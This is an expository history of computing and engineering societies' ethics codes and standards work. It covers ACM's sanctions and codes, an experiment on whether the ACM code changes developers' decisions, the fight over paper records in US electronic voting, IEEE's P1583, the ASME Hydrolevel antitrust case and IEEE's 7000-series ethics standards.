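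Since about 2022 ACM has kept a database of sanctioned people, which organisers check before they appoint reviewers or accept authors. In its first year they queried it almost 400,000 times, and it never returned anyone barred from the role in question. ACM takes this as evidence that offenders comply voluntarily. A ban on reviewing or publishing would mean little to a programmer at a bank or a car company who does not publish. An American court sentenced James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer, to 40 months in prison for his part in the emissions fraud.

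Cost and legal risk also discourage ACM from doing more. It spent over $125,000 on lawyers and investigators in the second half of 2022. When a committee under Wolf proposed telling more people about serious cases, a law firm warned of a significant risk of a defamation claim. A case about a product would be even riskier, since it could involve accusing a member's employer, and ACM can't compel a company to hand over its documents.

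Disciplining programmers for bad products may not be a good idea. Hundreds of people may work on one system, and those who wrote the code often had little say in what it was for. As Unger argued about engineers, the pressure usually comes from managers, and ACM can discipline only those managers who are members.

### The software engineering code and the refusal of licensing

In the 1990s ACM came close to helping create a licence to practise software engineering, which would have given a code of ethics much more force. It worked with the IEEE Computer Society to make software engineering a recognised profession. The two societies planned to define what software engineers should know, how universities should teach it and what ethical standards should apply.

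The ethical standard came first. By 1999 ACM and IEEE-CS had both approved their joint *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice* as the standard for teaching and practising software engineering. Gotterbarn led the work on this code too. It has eight principles, starting with the public interest, and a longer version spells out what each one means. For example, engineers should approve software only if they have good grounds to believe it is safe and has passed appropriate tests. According to the preamble, both versions are needed because details alone can become "legalistic and tedious" and aspirations alone can become "high sounding but empty". ACM's codes of 1972 and 1992 had each leaned towards one of these faults.

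In *How the New Software Engineering Code of Ethics Affects You*, Gotterbarn (1999), the code's chief author, asked whether the code could guide professionals' decisions or make them aware of what they were accountable for. A state licensing board could have made them legally accountable. Texas had begun to license software engineers in 1998, but ACM's council declared in 1999 that it opposed licensing at that time because it was premature and would not solve the problems of software quality and reliability. In 2000 ACM left the joint effort, which its leaders thought was heading towards licensing.

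ACM had a good case against licensing software engineers. Examiners need an agreed body of knowledge to test, and software engineers disagreed about which methods made software reliable. A licence might have assured the public of a competence that nobody could measure. Applicants also had to pass a general engineering examination covering subjects such as thermodynamics, which few programmers had studied. Supporters of licensing could reply that agreement might never come, and that programmers were already writing software for aircraft and medical devices.

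The Computer Society carried on, and a licensing examination in software engineering opened in 2013. Only 81 people took it, over five sittings, before the state boards' national council dropped it in 2019. The main reason for the low numbers is probably that employers did not require a licence, which is also why most other engineers are unlicensed. If so, ACM's support would have made little difference unless states had also made licences compulsory for safety-critical software.

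### Testing the code on programmers

Because there is no licensing and there are so few disciplinary cases, the codes' effect depends mainly on what people do after reading them. ACM says its code serves as a basis for ethical decisions. In 2018, the year of the new code, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill of North Carolina State University tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, adapting an experiment that Margaret Anne Cleek and Sherry Lynn Leonard had run on business students in the 1990s.

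The study's team first interviewed software researchers about ethical decisions at work, but they could not remember any or were uncomfortable discussing them. The team then found 82 relevant posts tagged "ethics" on a question-and-answer site for programmers and wrote short scenarios from them. It kept 11 scenarios, seven based on the posts and four taken from Cleek and Leonard, and favoured those on which a small pilot group had disagreed. The subjects included collecting users' data, reporting problems, being honest with customers and copying other people's work. For each scenario, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

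The participants were 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience. All read that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. About half read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others, 29 students and 49 professionals, read that the backbone was the ACM code. They saw a short version of the code and could open the full text in another tab.

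The team compared the answers scenario by scenario, with a correction for making many comparisons, and found no significant difference on any of them, among students or professionals. The result was the same when it counted only students who had opened the page or spent at least thirty seconds on it. Two scenarios resembled recent scandals, and there the proportions choosing the dubious action were as follows:

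| Action | Students shown the code | Other students | Professionals shown the code | Other professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write software that evades a test, as at Volkswagen | 5 of 29 | 7 of 34 | 21 of 49 | 21 of 56 |
| Take company data home on a personal drive | 0 of 29 | 1 of 34 | 5 of 49 | 6 of 56 |

Two in five professionals were willing to write the cheating software, and the code made no visible difference to them.

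The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect, such as a difference of ten percentage points. With about fifty professionals in each group, a difference on a single question had to be almost 20 points to count as significant, even before the correction. The largest gap was in a scenario on intellectual property, where 71% of the professionals shown the code chose one of the two actions, compared with 50% of those not shown it. One gap of that size among 22 comparisons could easily arise by chance.

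The comparison group had also read that their company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured only what the ACM code adds to a general reminder. The participants saw the code once, chose between two actions and reported what they would do, which may differ from what they would do with a job at stake. The test favored the code in one respect, because few real employers make it central to their culture. NC State (2018) quoted Emerson Murphy-Hill, one of the three researchers, as saying that keeping an up-to-date code was admirable but that they could find no effect on developers' decisions.

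Knowing about a scandal seemed to matter more. After the questionnaire, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen case, and none of them had been willing to write the cheating software. Of the 44 who did not mention it, 12 had been willing. The difference was statistically significant, and McNamara and colleagues suggested teaching through such stories. It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a website that reviews software engineering research, drew the same lesson but pointed out that the sample was very small. The researchers also did not randomly assign which students knew about the scandal. Students who follow the news may be more careful to begin with, and anyone who recognised the case could see which answer was wrong.

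Earlier studies in other fields had mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and two, including Cleek and Leonard's, that found no significant effect. In computing, a 1996 study by Susan Harrington found that codes did little to stop information systems staff from misusing computers. A large 2010 review that pooled research on unethical choices at work helps to explain the disagreement. It found that having a code made little difference by itself, whereas enforcing one was associated with better behaviour. The 2018 experiment suggests that showing developers a code once does not change their answers by much. Critics of AI ethics guidelines have since cited it as proof that such documents do nothing, which is a broader claim than it supports.

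### Teaching, accreditation and moral support

Defenders of the codes reply that a code works slowly and that nobody expects a single reading to change a decision. Teachers use it to train students, accreditors require universities to cover ethics, and an engineer under pressure can cite it as the view of the whole profession. ACM's ethics committee wrote in 2016 that the 1992 code had served in all these ways and had also helped to settle legal questions, but the committee gave no figures.

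McNamara and colleagues incidentally collected some evidence on how well the teaching works. Only 24 of their 63 students, all in a software engineering course, and 39 of their 105 professionals said they knew ACM and knew it had a code. These shares are low for a text that ACM and others have taught from since 1992. The committee had warned that a code has little influence if it "languishes on an unvisited website". Students may have absorbed the principles without remembering where they came from, which a test of recognition would miss.

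Accreditation is a stronger mechanism because universities that want it have to comply. In the United States, ACM is one of the societies that help set the criteria for accrediting computing degrees, which require graduates to be able to make judgements based on legal and ethical principles. ACM has therefore helped change what universities teach, though this requirement doesn't cover what employers build. In Australia, a talk published as *The ACS Code of Ethics* urged the Australian Computer Society to refuse accreditation to courses without ethics. The society's certification for professionals already had a compulsory part on the subject. The speaker also described government purchasing rules that required both the officials who bought computer systems and the people who sold to them to subscribe to a code. Such rules affect companies through their sales, which ACM's code can't do.

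In an interview with Tansey (2018), in *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society*, Gotterbarn cited the protest by thousands of Google employees that April against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. He offered it as a sign of the times, not as an effect of ACM's new code. The article calls the protest a walkout, but it was a letter. Google staff walked out that November, over sexual harassment. Google later announced that it would not renew the Maven contract, so the protest did change a company's practice. But the employees had appealed to Google's own motto, "Don't be evil", and ACM adopted its code two months after their letter. ACM said it hoped the code would become part of the industry's "ethical ambience", an influence too diffuse to measure.

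ACM offers a member in trouble less help than IEEE's hotline once did. Its ethics committee answers questions about the code, and the committee's online column, "Ask an Ethicist", replies to a selection of readers. Neither service includes an investigation of the employer or help in court. By mid-2024 the committee had spent about $23,000 on its listed projects, such as explanatory articles and a study of whether the code could apply to non-members. The committee wanted to reach practitioners, but only four of its 21 members came from industry.

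### IFIP's international code

The codes also spread from one society to another, though slowly. After Sackman's 1988 proposal, IFIP produced a draft international code, and much of the section on leaders of organisations in ACM's 1992 code came from that draft. The IFIP draft covered the duties of companies and governments, which most codes for individual professionals neglected.

IFIP could not agree on the code, so in Hamburg in September 1994 its General Assembly adopted recommendations to help national societies write their own. According to IFIP's *Ethics of Computing Committees* (2018), IFIP then analysed the national societies' existing codes and published the analysis in 1996, with advice for societies that wanted to update a code or write their first. Its ethics group explained in IFIP's *Criteria and procedures* (2018) that IFIP's members were too diverse for the group to be prescriptive.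 It offered a framework that left room for national and organisational cultures, but thought every code should meet certain minimum criteria.

Gotterbarn, who by then led the ethics group, helped break the deadlock. In 2019 he and David Kreps, the chair of IFIP's committee on computers and society, proposed adapting ACM's 2018 code. The General Assembly approved, and a small group consulted the member societies and wrote a new introduction. IFIP launched the code in September 2020. The societies presumably found it easier to accept a finished text that had been through two years of public comment than a draft that each of them could amend. IFIP left its members free to decide whether to use the code.

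South Africa's computing society, the Institute of Information Technology Professionals South Africa (IITPSA, 2021), adopted the code under its own name within a year. By 2024 ACM's committee was also talking to BCS, the British computing society, about adopting it. The code has changed the rules of several societies. But IFIP's members are national societies, not individuals, so a programmer can face discipline under its code only where one of those societies chooses to enforce it.

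## Computer scientists and electronic voting in the United States

ACM's 1992 code asked members to share technical knowledge with the public, including what computers cannot do. Some members had already been doing this about elections for years. In 1985 ACM's Committee on Computers and Public Policy started the RISKS Forum, an online digest of computer failures and dangers that Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International in California, edited for decades. By 1986 its contributors were discussing the computers that counted votes. They worried that outsiders could not examine the software, and that a fault or a dishonest programmer could change a result without leaving a trace.

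Few officials took notice until November 2000, when the presidential election depended on badly punched cards in Florida. In October 2002 Congress passed the Help America Vote Act, which set aside $3.8 billion to modernise voting, according to Scientific American's *Ballot Breakdown*. Many states spent their share on direct recording electronic machines, which take votes by touchscreen or push button and store them in memory.

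These machines counted quickly, and blind voters could use them through headphones without help, which mattered because the act required an accessible machine in every polling place. John Wack, who worked on voting standards at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), pointed out in OpenElections' *In Good Company* (2014) that a computer can also stop voters from making common mistakes. He thought officials had to weigh the lack of a paper trail against such benefits.

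### Why a recount repeats the error

Suppose 1,000 people vote on a paperless machine, 510 for Adams and 490 for Baker. A software fault stores 20 of the Adams votes as votes for Baker, so the machine reports that Baker won 510 to 490. The total still matches the number of voters who signed in. If Adams asks for a recount, officials can only have the machine read its memory again or print the stored votes, and both give the same wrong result. The 20 voters saw "Adams" on the screen but could not see what the software stored.

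Officials test voting machines before an election by casting a known set of votes and checking the totals. A short test would miss a fault that appears only after the 500th ballot, or code that a dishonest programmer had set to run only on election day. The 2002 act required a permanent paper record for recounts, but manufacturers could comply by printing the stored votes after the polls closed.

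Rebecca Mercuri, a computer scientist who wrote her doctoral thesis on electronic voting, had been promoting a remedy since 1993, in which the machine prints each vote and shows it to the voter behind glass. The voter accepts or cancels it before the paper drops into a box. In the example, if the software prints "Adams" but stores "Baker", a hand count of the paper gives 510 to 490 and exposes the fault. If it also prints "Baker", the voter can see the wrong name and cancel the ballot.

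Paper records help only if somebody counts at least some of them. If 20 of 1,000 ballots are recorded wrongly and officials can match each paper record to its electronic copy, a random check of 100 ballots has about an 88% chance of including at least one of the wrong ones.

Paperless machines could also lose votes altogether. In November 2004, a machine in Carteret County, North Carolina, ran out of memory but kept accepting voters. It lost 4,438 ballots, more than the 2,287-vote margin in one statewide race that year. *Preliminary Analysis of E-Voting Problems Highlights*, a paper on the 2004 election, contrasts this with paper ballots, which officials can recount if the counting software fails. North Carolina's legislature required paper records in 2005.

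### Petitions and stolen votes in the laboratory

Early in 2003 David Dill, a computer scientist at Stanford, opposed a plan by the university's home county, Santa Clara, to buy paperless voting machines. He also started a petition, the *Resolution on Electronic Voting*, which warned that nobody could reliably detect errors or rigging in such machines. Its signatories said that replacing a working system of scanned paper ballots with these machines would be a major step backwards. Hundreds of computer scientists signed, and in 2004 the campaign became an organisation, Verified Voting.

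The campaigners had argued from general principles because manufacturers kept their software secret. Then an activist, Bev Harris, found source code from Diebold, a leading manufacturer, on an unprotected website. In July 2003 Tadayoshi Kohno, Adam Stubblefield, Aviel Rubin and Dan Wallach, researchers from Johns Hopkins and Rice universities, published an analysis of the code. They found that a voter could make a counterfeit smart card and vote many times. They also found that the programmers had written a single encryption key into the code, so anyone who learned the key could read or alter data on every machine.

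Diebold replied that the code was out of date and that poll workers would prevent such attacks. Critics also pointed out Rubin's tie to a rival election company, which he then cut. Maryland, which was buying Diebold's machines, hired the consulting firm SAIC to check the findings. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, SAIC broadly confirmed them and judged the system "at a high risk of compromise" (EFF 2003). Maryland tightened its procedures but kept the machines until 2016.

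Three years later, a team at Princeton obtained a Diebold machine and showed that someone with a minute's access could install software that moved votes and altered the machine's logs to match. The software could spread between machines on the memory cards that officials used to load ballots. The team demonstrated this in a laboratory, and neither it nor the earlier researchers found that anyone had stolen an election this way.

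On 25 August 2004, ACM's governing council recommended that voting systems let each voter inspect a physical record, such as paper, as an independent check on the machine's count. USACM, the society's committee on American public policy, had supplied most of the content. Grove (2004) explains in *ACM Statement on Voting Systems* that ACM first asked its members for their views, and 95% of the nearly 4,600 who answered agreed. Respondents were a small, self-selected share of the membership, so the poll shows strong support only among interested members.

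Other groups reached similar views. The Caltech/MIT Voting Technology Project's *Statement on Verifying the Vote and Auditing Elections* (2004) called for all new equipment to have an audit system that voters could check. The League of Women Voters, a large civic organisation whose leaders had at first defended paperless machines, resolved at its 2006 convention that the paper should be the official record of the vote (League of Women Voters, *Electronic Voting*).

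Rush Holt, a congressman from New Jersey, introduced a bill in May 2003 to require a paper record of each vote, checked by the voter. Congress did not enact it or his later versions. Some supporters of the legislation told eWeek that lawmakers did not want to acknowledge that the Help America Vote Act of 2002 had led states to buy machines in haste.

### IEEE's project P1583

IEEE had started writing a standard for voting machines, project P1583, in 2001. Under its procedure, a working group drafts a standard and a wider group of IEEE members then votes on it. P1583 could have had effects well beyond IEEE because the 2002 act gave the institute a seat on the committee that advised the government on voting machine guidelines.

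Herb Deutsch, an employee of Election Systems & Software, the largest manufacturer of voting equipment, chaired the drafting committee. Most members of the working group represented manufacturers, which Scientific American described as common in standards work. Dill, Mercuri and Barbara Simons, a former president of ACM, wanted the standard to require a record that voters could check, but the 2003 draft did not require one.

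The dispute came to a head in a conference call on 16 September 2003, which Salon's *Another case of electronic vote-tampering?* (2003) reconstructed from interviews. The agenda was to admit seven new members, including Dill and Simons, and then decide whether the draft was ready for a vote. A security expert from SAIC moved to reverse the order, and the motion passed. The group therefore opened the draft for voting before admitting the newcomers, which left them no say on it. When Simons and others tried to reopen the matter, another member moved to adjourn, and that motion passed by one vote.

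Another critic, Alice Allen, whose company made vote-counting software, said that the chairman of ES&S had told her she had to attend three meetings before she could vote, when the rules required one. Mercuri proposed a run-off election whenever a machine's error rate was larger than the margin between candidates. The editing committee rejected this as "not achievable by any known means" without specifying which part of the proposal was unachievable.

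None of the industry's representatives answered Salon's questions, so their side comes mainly from a member who asked not to be named. The member said the critics had grandstanded, repeated themselves and intimidated the people running the meetings in pursuit of a "political agenda". Susan Tatiner, an IEEE standards manager, said such bitterness was not especially unusual and that a committee had to consider every comment but did not have to accept it.

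EFF urged the public to object, and nearly 500 people wrote to IEEE's leaders. On 22 September the draft failed in the working group by 13 votes to 6, which also ended the wider vote. The manufacturers had an advantage in running the meetings, but they could not get the draft approved. At least some of the 13 opponents had probably joined before the dispute over new members.

The group revised the draft and sent a new version to the federal advisory committee at the end of 2004. Mercuri (2004) called the new version considerably improved but still highly flawed in a memorandum to the committee, *Lack of Security Assurances and Auditability Requirements in the IEEE P1583 Draft*. She wrote that many manufacturers had resisted a requirement for paper ballots, and that some also wanted the standard to exempt commercial software from inspection because its makers kept the code secret. She also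 thought some cryptographers had blurred the issue by changing "voter-verified" to "voter-verifiable", which could describe an electronic image of a ballot.

The standard's scope was another weakness. *P1583 IEEE Voting System Standard*, Deutsch's (2003) presentation to the government, lists the equipment that programmed the machines' memory devices among the exclusions. Mercuri warned that an attacker could get in through such equipment, and in 2006 the Princeton team spread its software through the memory cards. Another member, Klein, found in *Voting machine reliability and synopsis of comments to IEEE P1583 Draft 5.3.2* (2004) that the reliability requirements were substantially those of the government's 1990 and 2002 standards. A third, Kolwicz, asked the government in *IEEE standards project P1583 Standards for Voting Equipment* (2004) to reject the draft and keep manufacturers out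 of the work.

IEEE never approved the standard. Wack later explained that government bodies took over writing guidelines after the 2002 act. The institute returned to voting in 2011 with a narrower project. In *An IEEE Standards Group Wants All Election Computer Systems To Speak The Same Language*, Perry describes the aim as a common data format that would let one company's election software read another's files. Wack told OpenElections that the first group working on a format for election results had about 20 people and made very slow progress, partly because some members cared more about procedure than about finishing. A smaller group of election officials, manufacturers and data specialists then worked much more smoothly.

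### The states examine their machines

Secretaries of state, who run elections in most states, could refuse to approve a machine. California's secretary of state ordered paper records on all electronic machines in November 2003, and Nevada's did the same a month later. In 2007 California's new secretary of state, Debra Bowen, hired teams led by the computer scientists Matt Bishop and David Wagner to attack three manufacturers' machines and read their code. The teams defeated the security of all three manufacturers' machines. Bowen withdrew approval and restored it with conditions. Most polling places could then use only one Diebold or Sequoia electronic machine, mainly for voters with disabilities. Ohio's review the same year found serious weaknesses in every system it covered.

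Manufacturers and county officials objected that the Californian teams had the source code and unlimited access, with no poll workers watching. This is a fair point about how likely an attack is, but a weaker argument against requiring paper records, which also help catch honest mistakes.

In 2006, about 18,000 people who voted on paperless machines in Sarasota County, Florida, had no vote recorded for Congress, in a race decided by 369 votes. Computer scientists reviewed the code and found no fault that would explain the missing votes, and many researchers blamed a confusing screen layout. But without paper ballots, nobody could check what the voters had intended. In 2007, Florida's legislature voted to replace most of the state's electronic machines with scanned paper ballots.

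### Software independence

The federal government had published voluntary standards for voting machines since 1990. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Voluntary Voting System Guidelines* explains that many states bought only machines certified under them, so manufacturers treated them as mandatory. The 2002 act made a new agency, the Election Assistance Commission, responsible for the standards. Its 2005 guidelines specified how a machine should print a paper record for voters to check, but did not require machines to print one.

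In 2006 Wack and Ronald Rivest, an MIT cryptographer, proposed a more general test called software independence. A voting system passes if people can detect any wrong result caused by a hidden fault or alteration in its software. The paperless machine in the example fails because the fault changed the winner and no check could reveal it. A machine with a paper record passes even if its software is faulty, because a hand count can reveal the error. The test does not require paper, so a cryptographic method that lets voters and observers check the count can also pass.

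Rivest proposed that the federal advisory committee adopt a requirement of this kind. In December 2006 the members split 6 to 6, two short of the eight votes he needed, according to *Panel Rejects E-Voting Protections*, an Associated Press report published by Truthdig. The next day the committee accepted a version that applied only to future machines.

By then IEEE's voting committee had moved closer to the critics' position. *Comments on the August 31, 2007 Draft* (Kaner 2008) reports a poll in which most respondents wanted electronic machines limited, as far as practical, to disabled voters who could not otherwise vote unaided. Cem Kaner, a professor of software engineering whom IEEE had nominated to the federal committee, wanted manufacturers to publish their code and laboratories to publish their tests. He also warned that giving voters a record to check was not enough, because probably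 only a small percentage would check it.

The commission then lost its members and for some years could not approve new guidelines. In February 2021 it adopted version 2.0 of the guidelines, which required software independence, fourteen years after the committee had accepted the idea. Machines certified under older versions kept their certification. In May 2025 the four commissioners unanimously recommended, but did not require, paper records for every vote (Election Assistance Commission, 2025).

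### The share of votes on paper

Published figures on paper records measure different things. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute in New York, estimates how many votes are cast with a paper record. Election Law Blog quotes the centre's figure for 2016, and Norden (2024), in *Some Good News for Donald Trump*, gives its forecast for 2024. Declare News' *What Is Meant by the Term 'Paper Ballots'* counts registered voters in places with paperless machines, and the Election Assistance Commission counts local election jurisdictions.

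| Year | What the figure counts | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Votes with a paper record | 82% | Election Law Blog |
| 2020 | Registered voters given paperless machines | 9% | Declare News |
| 2024 | Votes with a paper record, forecast | About 98% | Norden |
| 2024 | Registered voters given paperless machines | 1.3% | Declare News |
| 2025 | Jurisdictions with a paper record of every vote | Over 98% | Election Assistance Commission |

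The Bipartisan Policy Center's *United in Security* (2026) gives a lower figure, with 96% of ballots having a paper trail and 4% cast on paperless machines. This is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. Louisiana is the only state without a paper trail statewide, and it had about 1.9 million in-person votes in 2024, a little over 1% of the national total, according to the Election Assistance Commission's *2024 EAVS Data Brief* (2026). The 4% may include votes cast on electronic machines that do print a record.

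Sources also disagree about where paperless voting remains. Sherman (2026) names only Louisiana, while Votebeat (2025), an election news site, adds a handful of counties in Texas, Mississippi, Tennessee and Indiana. Texas gave its counties until 2026 to comply with a 2021 law requiring a paper trail. Some of Louisiana's machines are about 35 years old. In February 2026 the secretary of state said the $100 million replacement was still $25 million short.

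Paper records also vary in quality. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center, 27% of ballots come from ballot-marking devices, which print a ballot from the voter's touchscreen choices. Verified Voting (2019) warned that faulty or malicious software could print the wrong choice. In a mock election described in a 2020 study, University of Michigan researchers had such devices change one choice on every ballot. Without prompting, only 6.6% of voters told a poll worker that something was wrong. At that rate, one or two of the 20 Adams voters would complain, and a poll worker might assume they had pressed the wrong button.

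Paper records have not ended suspicion of voting machines. Nissenbaum (2026), in *Dolly Parton's sister claimed a voting machine switched her vote*, reports that stories of vote switching spread again before the November 2026 midterm elections, and that officials found no evidence for the sister's claim. The Trump administration also warned about foreign-made parts in the machines, though the experts in Votebeat's *Do Chinese-made parts pose a threat to U.S. voting machines?* (2026) thought the risk was low.

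### What moved the states

ACM's statement cannot have prompted the first state rules, because California and Nevada had ordered paper records about nine months before the council voted. It may have helped later by giving officials a respected body to cite. IEEE contributed less, since its earlier standard failed and its later one dealt with data formats. It may have influenced paper records mainly by giving critics a place to defeat a weak draft.

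The evidence is better for individual researchers than for the societies. Maryland ordered its review in response to the Johns Hopkins and Rice paper, and Bowen gave her reviewers' findings as reasons for her 2007 orders. The researchers can't be fully separated from the societies, because Simons had led ACM, IEEE's main security conference published the Diebold analysis, and RISKS had carried discussion of the problem for almost two decades. But the researchers chose the subject themselves, and activists such as Harris and EFF got them the code and the public attention.

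State officials and legislators had the power to change the machines, and they often acted after a local failure, as in North Carolina and Florida. Many counties had used scanned paper ballots all along, so the 82% figure for 2016 overstates what the campaign achieved.

Fear of foreign interference accounts for much of the rise in paper voting since then. After Russian hackers probed state election systems in 2016, Virginia withdrew its paperless machines in 2017, and Congress gave the states $380 million for election security in 2018 and $425 million more the following year. The Brennan Center attributes the increase up to 2020 largely to the replacement of old machines, often with federal money, and partly to postal voting, which grew during the pandemic. Officials could have responded to the hacking by buying newer paperless machines with better security, as many had after 2000, but by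 2017 computer scientists had spent years explaining why that would not be enough.

Money and alarm seem to have determined when the last large users of paperless voting machines replaced them. USACM repeated ACM's recommendation in 2014 in almost the same words, but Georgia, which had bought its machines in 2002, kept using them until 2019.

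## Standards as a means of influence: Hydrolevel and IEEE's ethics standards

IEEE's members never approved its voting machine standard, project P1583. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) was much more successful with its boiler standards, because state governments wanted rules and the society had a set ready.

### How a voluntary standard becomes compulsory

On 10 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. Massachusetts soon passed a boiler law and other states followed, so manufacturers who sold across state lines faced several sets of rules. ASME began work on a common code in 1911 and published it in 1915 as a book of 114 small pages. According to ASME's history of the code, the 2001 edition had over 16,000 pages, and more than 800 volunteers worked on it at any one time.

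A state gives such a code legal force by referring to it in its own rules. Ohio does this in the Ohio Administrative Code's *Accepted engineering practice and approved standards*, which names the edition that applies, so a new edition has no force until the state adopts it. A builder who follows the adopted edition has prima facie evidence of accepted engineering practice, meaning that officials assume the work is acceptable unless someone shows otherwise. Nebraska gives ASME more power by accepting its "code cases", which permit materials and methods that the main code does not cover, as soon as ASME publishes them, unless the chief boiler inspector rejects one.

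The *Tabulation of ASME Boiler and Pressure Vessel Codes* (2024), compiled by the National Board, an association of boiler inspectors, lists 47 states that require Section IV of the code, which covers heating boilers. West Virginia and Wyoming require other sections, and Idaho's row is blank. In *ASME Engineers Facing Off*, consumer campaigner Ralph Nader quotes a federal official on why agencies so often adopt ASME's standards: "It's the only game in town."

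Insurance, like laws and purchase contracts, can give force to a standard. Boiler Connection's *ASME Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code Overview*, a commercial guide, reports that insurers routinely demand compliance with NFPA 85, a fire protection standard for boilers, even in places that have not adopted it. After an accident, lawyers can cite a published standard in court as evidence of what a careful manufacturer would have done.

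ASME calls the safety record of equipment built to its code outstanding, but it offers no comparison with other equipment. Better steel and regular inspections spread during the same decades, so the code can't be the only reason for that record. The code has clearly changed practice, though, since manufacturers in most states can't legally ignore it.

### The letter about Hydrolevel's fuel cutoff

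A boiler that runs low on water can overheat or explode. Section IV therefore required heating boilers to have a device that cut off the fuel when the water fell to the lowest visible part of the gauge glass. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these cutoffs for decades. In the mid-1960s a small company, Hydrolevel, began selling one with a time delay, so that normal turbulence in the water would not keep turning the fuel on and off. Early in 1971 Brooklyn Union Gas, a large customer of McDonnell & Miller, decided to switch to Hydrolevel.

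John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted Section IV. Its chairman, T. R. Hardin, was a vice president of Hartford Steam Boiler, an insurance company. *ASME vs. Hydrolevel Corp* (1995), a teaching case from Texas A&M University, recounts a dinner at the Drake Hotel in Chicago that April, at which James and a sales executive, Eugene Mitchell, discussed the code with Hardin. They then arranged the letter in four steps:

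1. James drafted a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay would meet the code. Hardin suggested changes, and the letter went out under Mitchell's name without mentioning Hydrolevel.
2. ASME's staff followed their usual routine and passed the question to the subcommittee's chairman, Hardin, who had helped to write it.
3. Hardin treated his answer as an "unofficial communication", which meant that he did not have to show it to the whole subcommittee. He wrote that a cutoff had to act immediately.
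4. An ASME employee signed the answer, and it went out on the society's stationery on 29 April 1971.

McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code. But the code set the water level by which the fuel had to be cut off and did not forbid a delay. A delayed cutoff could comply if the installer set its probe high enough for the delay to end before the water reached that level.

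Hydrolevel learned of the letter early in 1972 from a former customer and demanded a correction. By then James chaired the subcommittee. He stayed out of its discussion but helped draft part of the reply. In June ASME confirmed the intent of the first letter but added that the code was not meant to prohibit time delays. Customers remained wary. Hydrolevel sued in 1975, after James had described his role to a Senate subcommittee. Before the trial, it sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

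### Why the Supreme Court held ASME liable

Hartford and the parent company of McDonnell & Miller settled. ASME went to trial because its officials believed that it had done nothing wrong and that settling would invite more suits. The society had not known of the plan and had gained nothing from it.

On 17 May 1982 the Supreme Court ruled against ASME by six votes to three. Justice Harry Blackmun's majority opinion, which FindLaw reprints, relied on apparent authority, the rule that an organisation is responsible for the acts of people who appear to outsiders to speak for it, even if they are secretly serving someone else. Customers believed the letter because it came from ASME, and Hardin could send it only because ASME had made him chairman.

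Blackmun rejected two narrower tests that ASME proposed. The first would have made a society liable only if it had approved its volunteers' conduct, which Blackmun said would reward a society for not finding out what they were doing. The second would have limited liability to volunteers who meant to benefit the society, but a competitor suffers the same harm whatever they intended. He also described ASME as in effect an "extra-governmental agency", since its codes determined which products could be sold in much of the country.

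Justice Lewis Powell argued for the dissenters that a charity with 90,000 members could not police everyone who answered its mail. ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone. He warned that under the majority's rule a society might have to pay damages if an employee stole its stationery, and that some societies might stop answering questions about safety. IEEE and four other organisations filed briefs supporting ASME, while the federal government supported Hydrolevel.

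Powell was right that the Court did not need such a broad rule, because the jury had already found ASME liable under a narrower one. His claim that societies could not protect themselves was less convincing, since ASME had already changed its procedures by the time of the ruling. Blackmun also left room for honest judgements about safety, noting that nobody in the case was challenging a good-faith interpretation with a reasonable basis in health or safety.

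### The cost and the new rules on conflicts of interest

American antitrust law triples damages. The first jury set Hydrolevel's loss at $3.3 million, and the judge subtracted the $800,000 from the earlier settlements and tripled the rest, for an award of $7.5 million. An appeals court upheld ASME's liability but found the damages excessive. In the retrial after the Supreme Court's decision, a second jury set the loss at $1.1 million, or $3.3 million once tripled. The parties, who were also disputing legal fees, settled for $4.75 million.

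That was nearly 40% of ASME's annual operating budget at the time of the ruling. McDonnell & Miller, which had benefited from the letter, settled for $725,000. Powell had complained about this imbalance, though it resulted partly from ASME's decision to go to trial.

The Texas A&M case lists what ASME changed:

- At least five people must review an interpretation of a code before its release, instead of two.
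- ASME publishes its interpretations, so competitors can see and challenge them. Before, only the inquirer and the committee saw them.
- Its letterhead for interpretations warns that they may change and that people can appeal.
- Staff and committee volunteers must sign a statement that they will follow rules on conflicts of interest.
- Every committee reviews its own work every two years, including whether it has served the public interest.

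These rules were still in place more than thirty years later, when an ASME (2014) guide required volunteers to accept the society's policies on ethics and conflicts of interest. Other societies also took notice. In September 1982 the magazine *Association Management* reported that a briefing on Hydrolevel had filled the conference centre of the society for association executives. In 2004 Congress reduced the risk to standards bodies by exempting from triple damages those that register their activities.

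Publication is probably the most important of ASME's changes, because Hardin's letter harmed Hydrolevel while the company did not know it existed. Signed statements are less useful against people who mean to hide something. The rules also leave manufacturers' employees on the committees. They protect competitors more directly than the public, since Hydrolevel could sue over lost sales, but a family hurt by a code that was too lax would have no antitrust claim.

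### From "Ethically Aligned Design" to the 7000 series

In 2016 IEEE began applying its standards work to the ethics of autonomous systems. Its Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems recruited hundreds of volunteers to write *Ethically Aligned Design*, published as a draft that December and in a full edition in 2019. The full edition has eight general principles: human rights, well-being, people's control of their data, effectiveness, transparency, accountability, awareness of misuse, and competence. In blog posts for SSIT's new standards committee, Schuelke-Leech and Jordan (2019) explained why such work belonged in a standards body. They wrote that most engineers met the subject only in one compulsory university course, and that the committee wanted to put social concerns into the standards engineers use at work.

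A book of principles gives a designer little to test. IEEE therefore also began a series of standards, numbered from 7000. These are some of the published ones:

| Standard | Subject |
|---|---|
| IEEE 7000-2021 | A process for handling ethical concerns while designing a system |
| IEEE 7001-2021 | Transparency of autonomous systems |
| IEEE 7002-2022 | A process for protecting personal data |
| IEEE 7003-2024 | Bias in algorithms |
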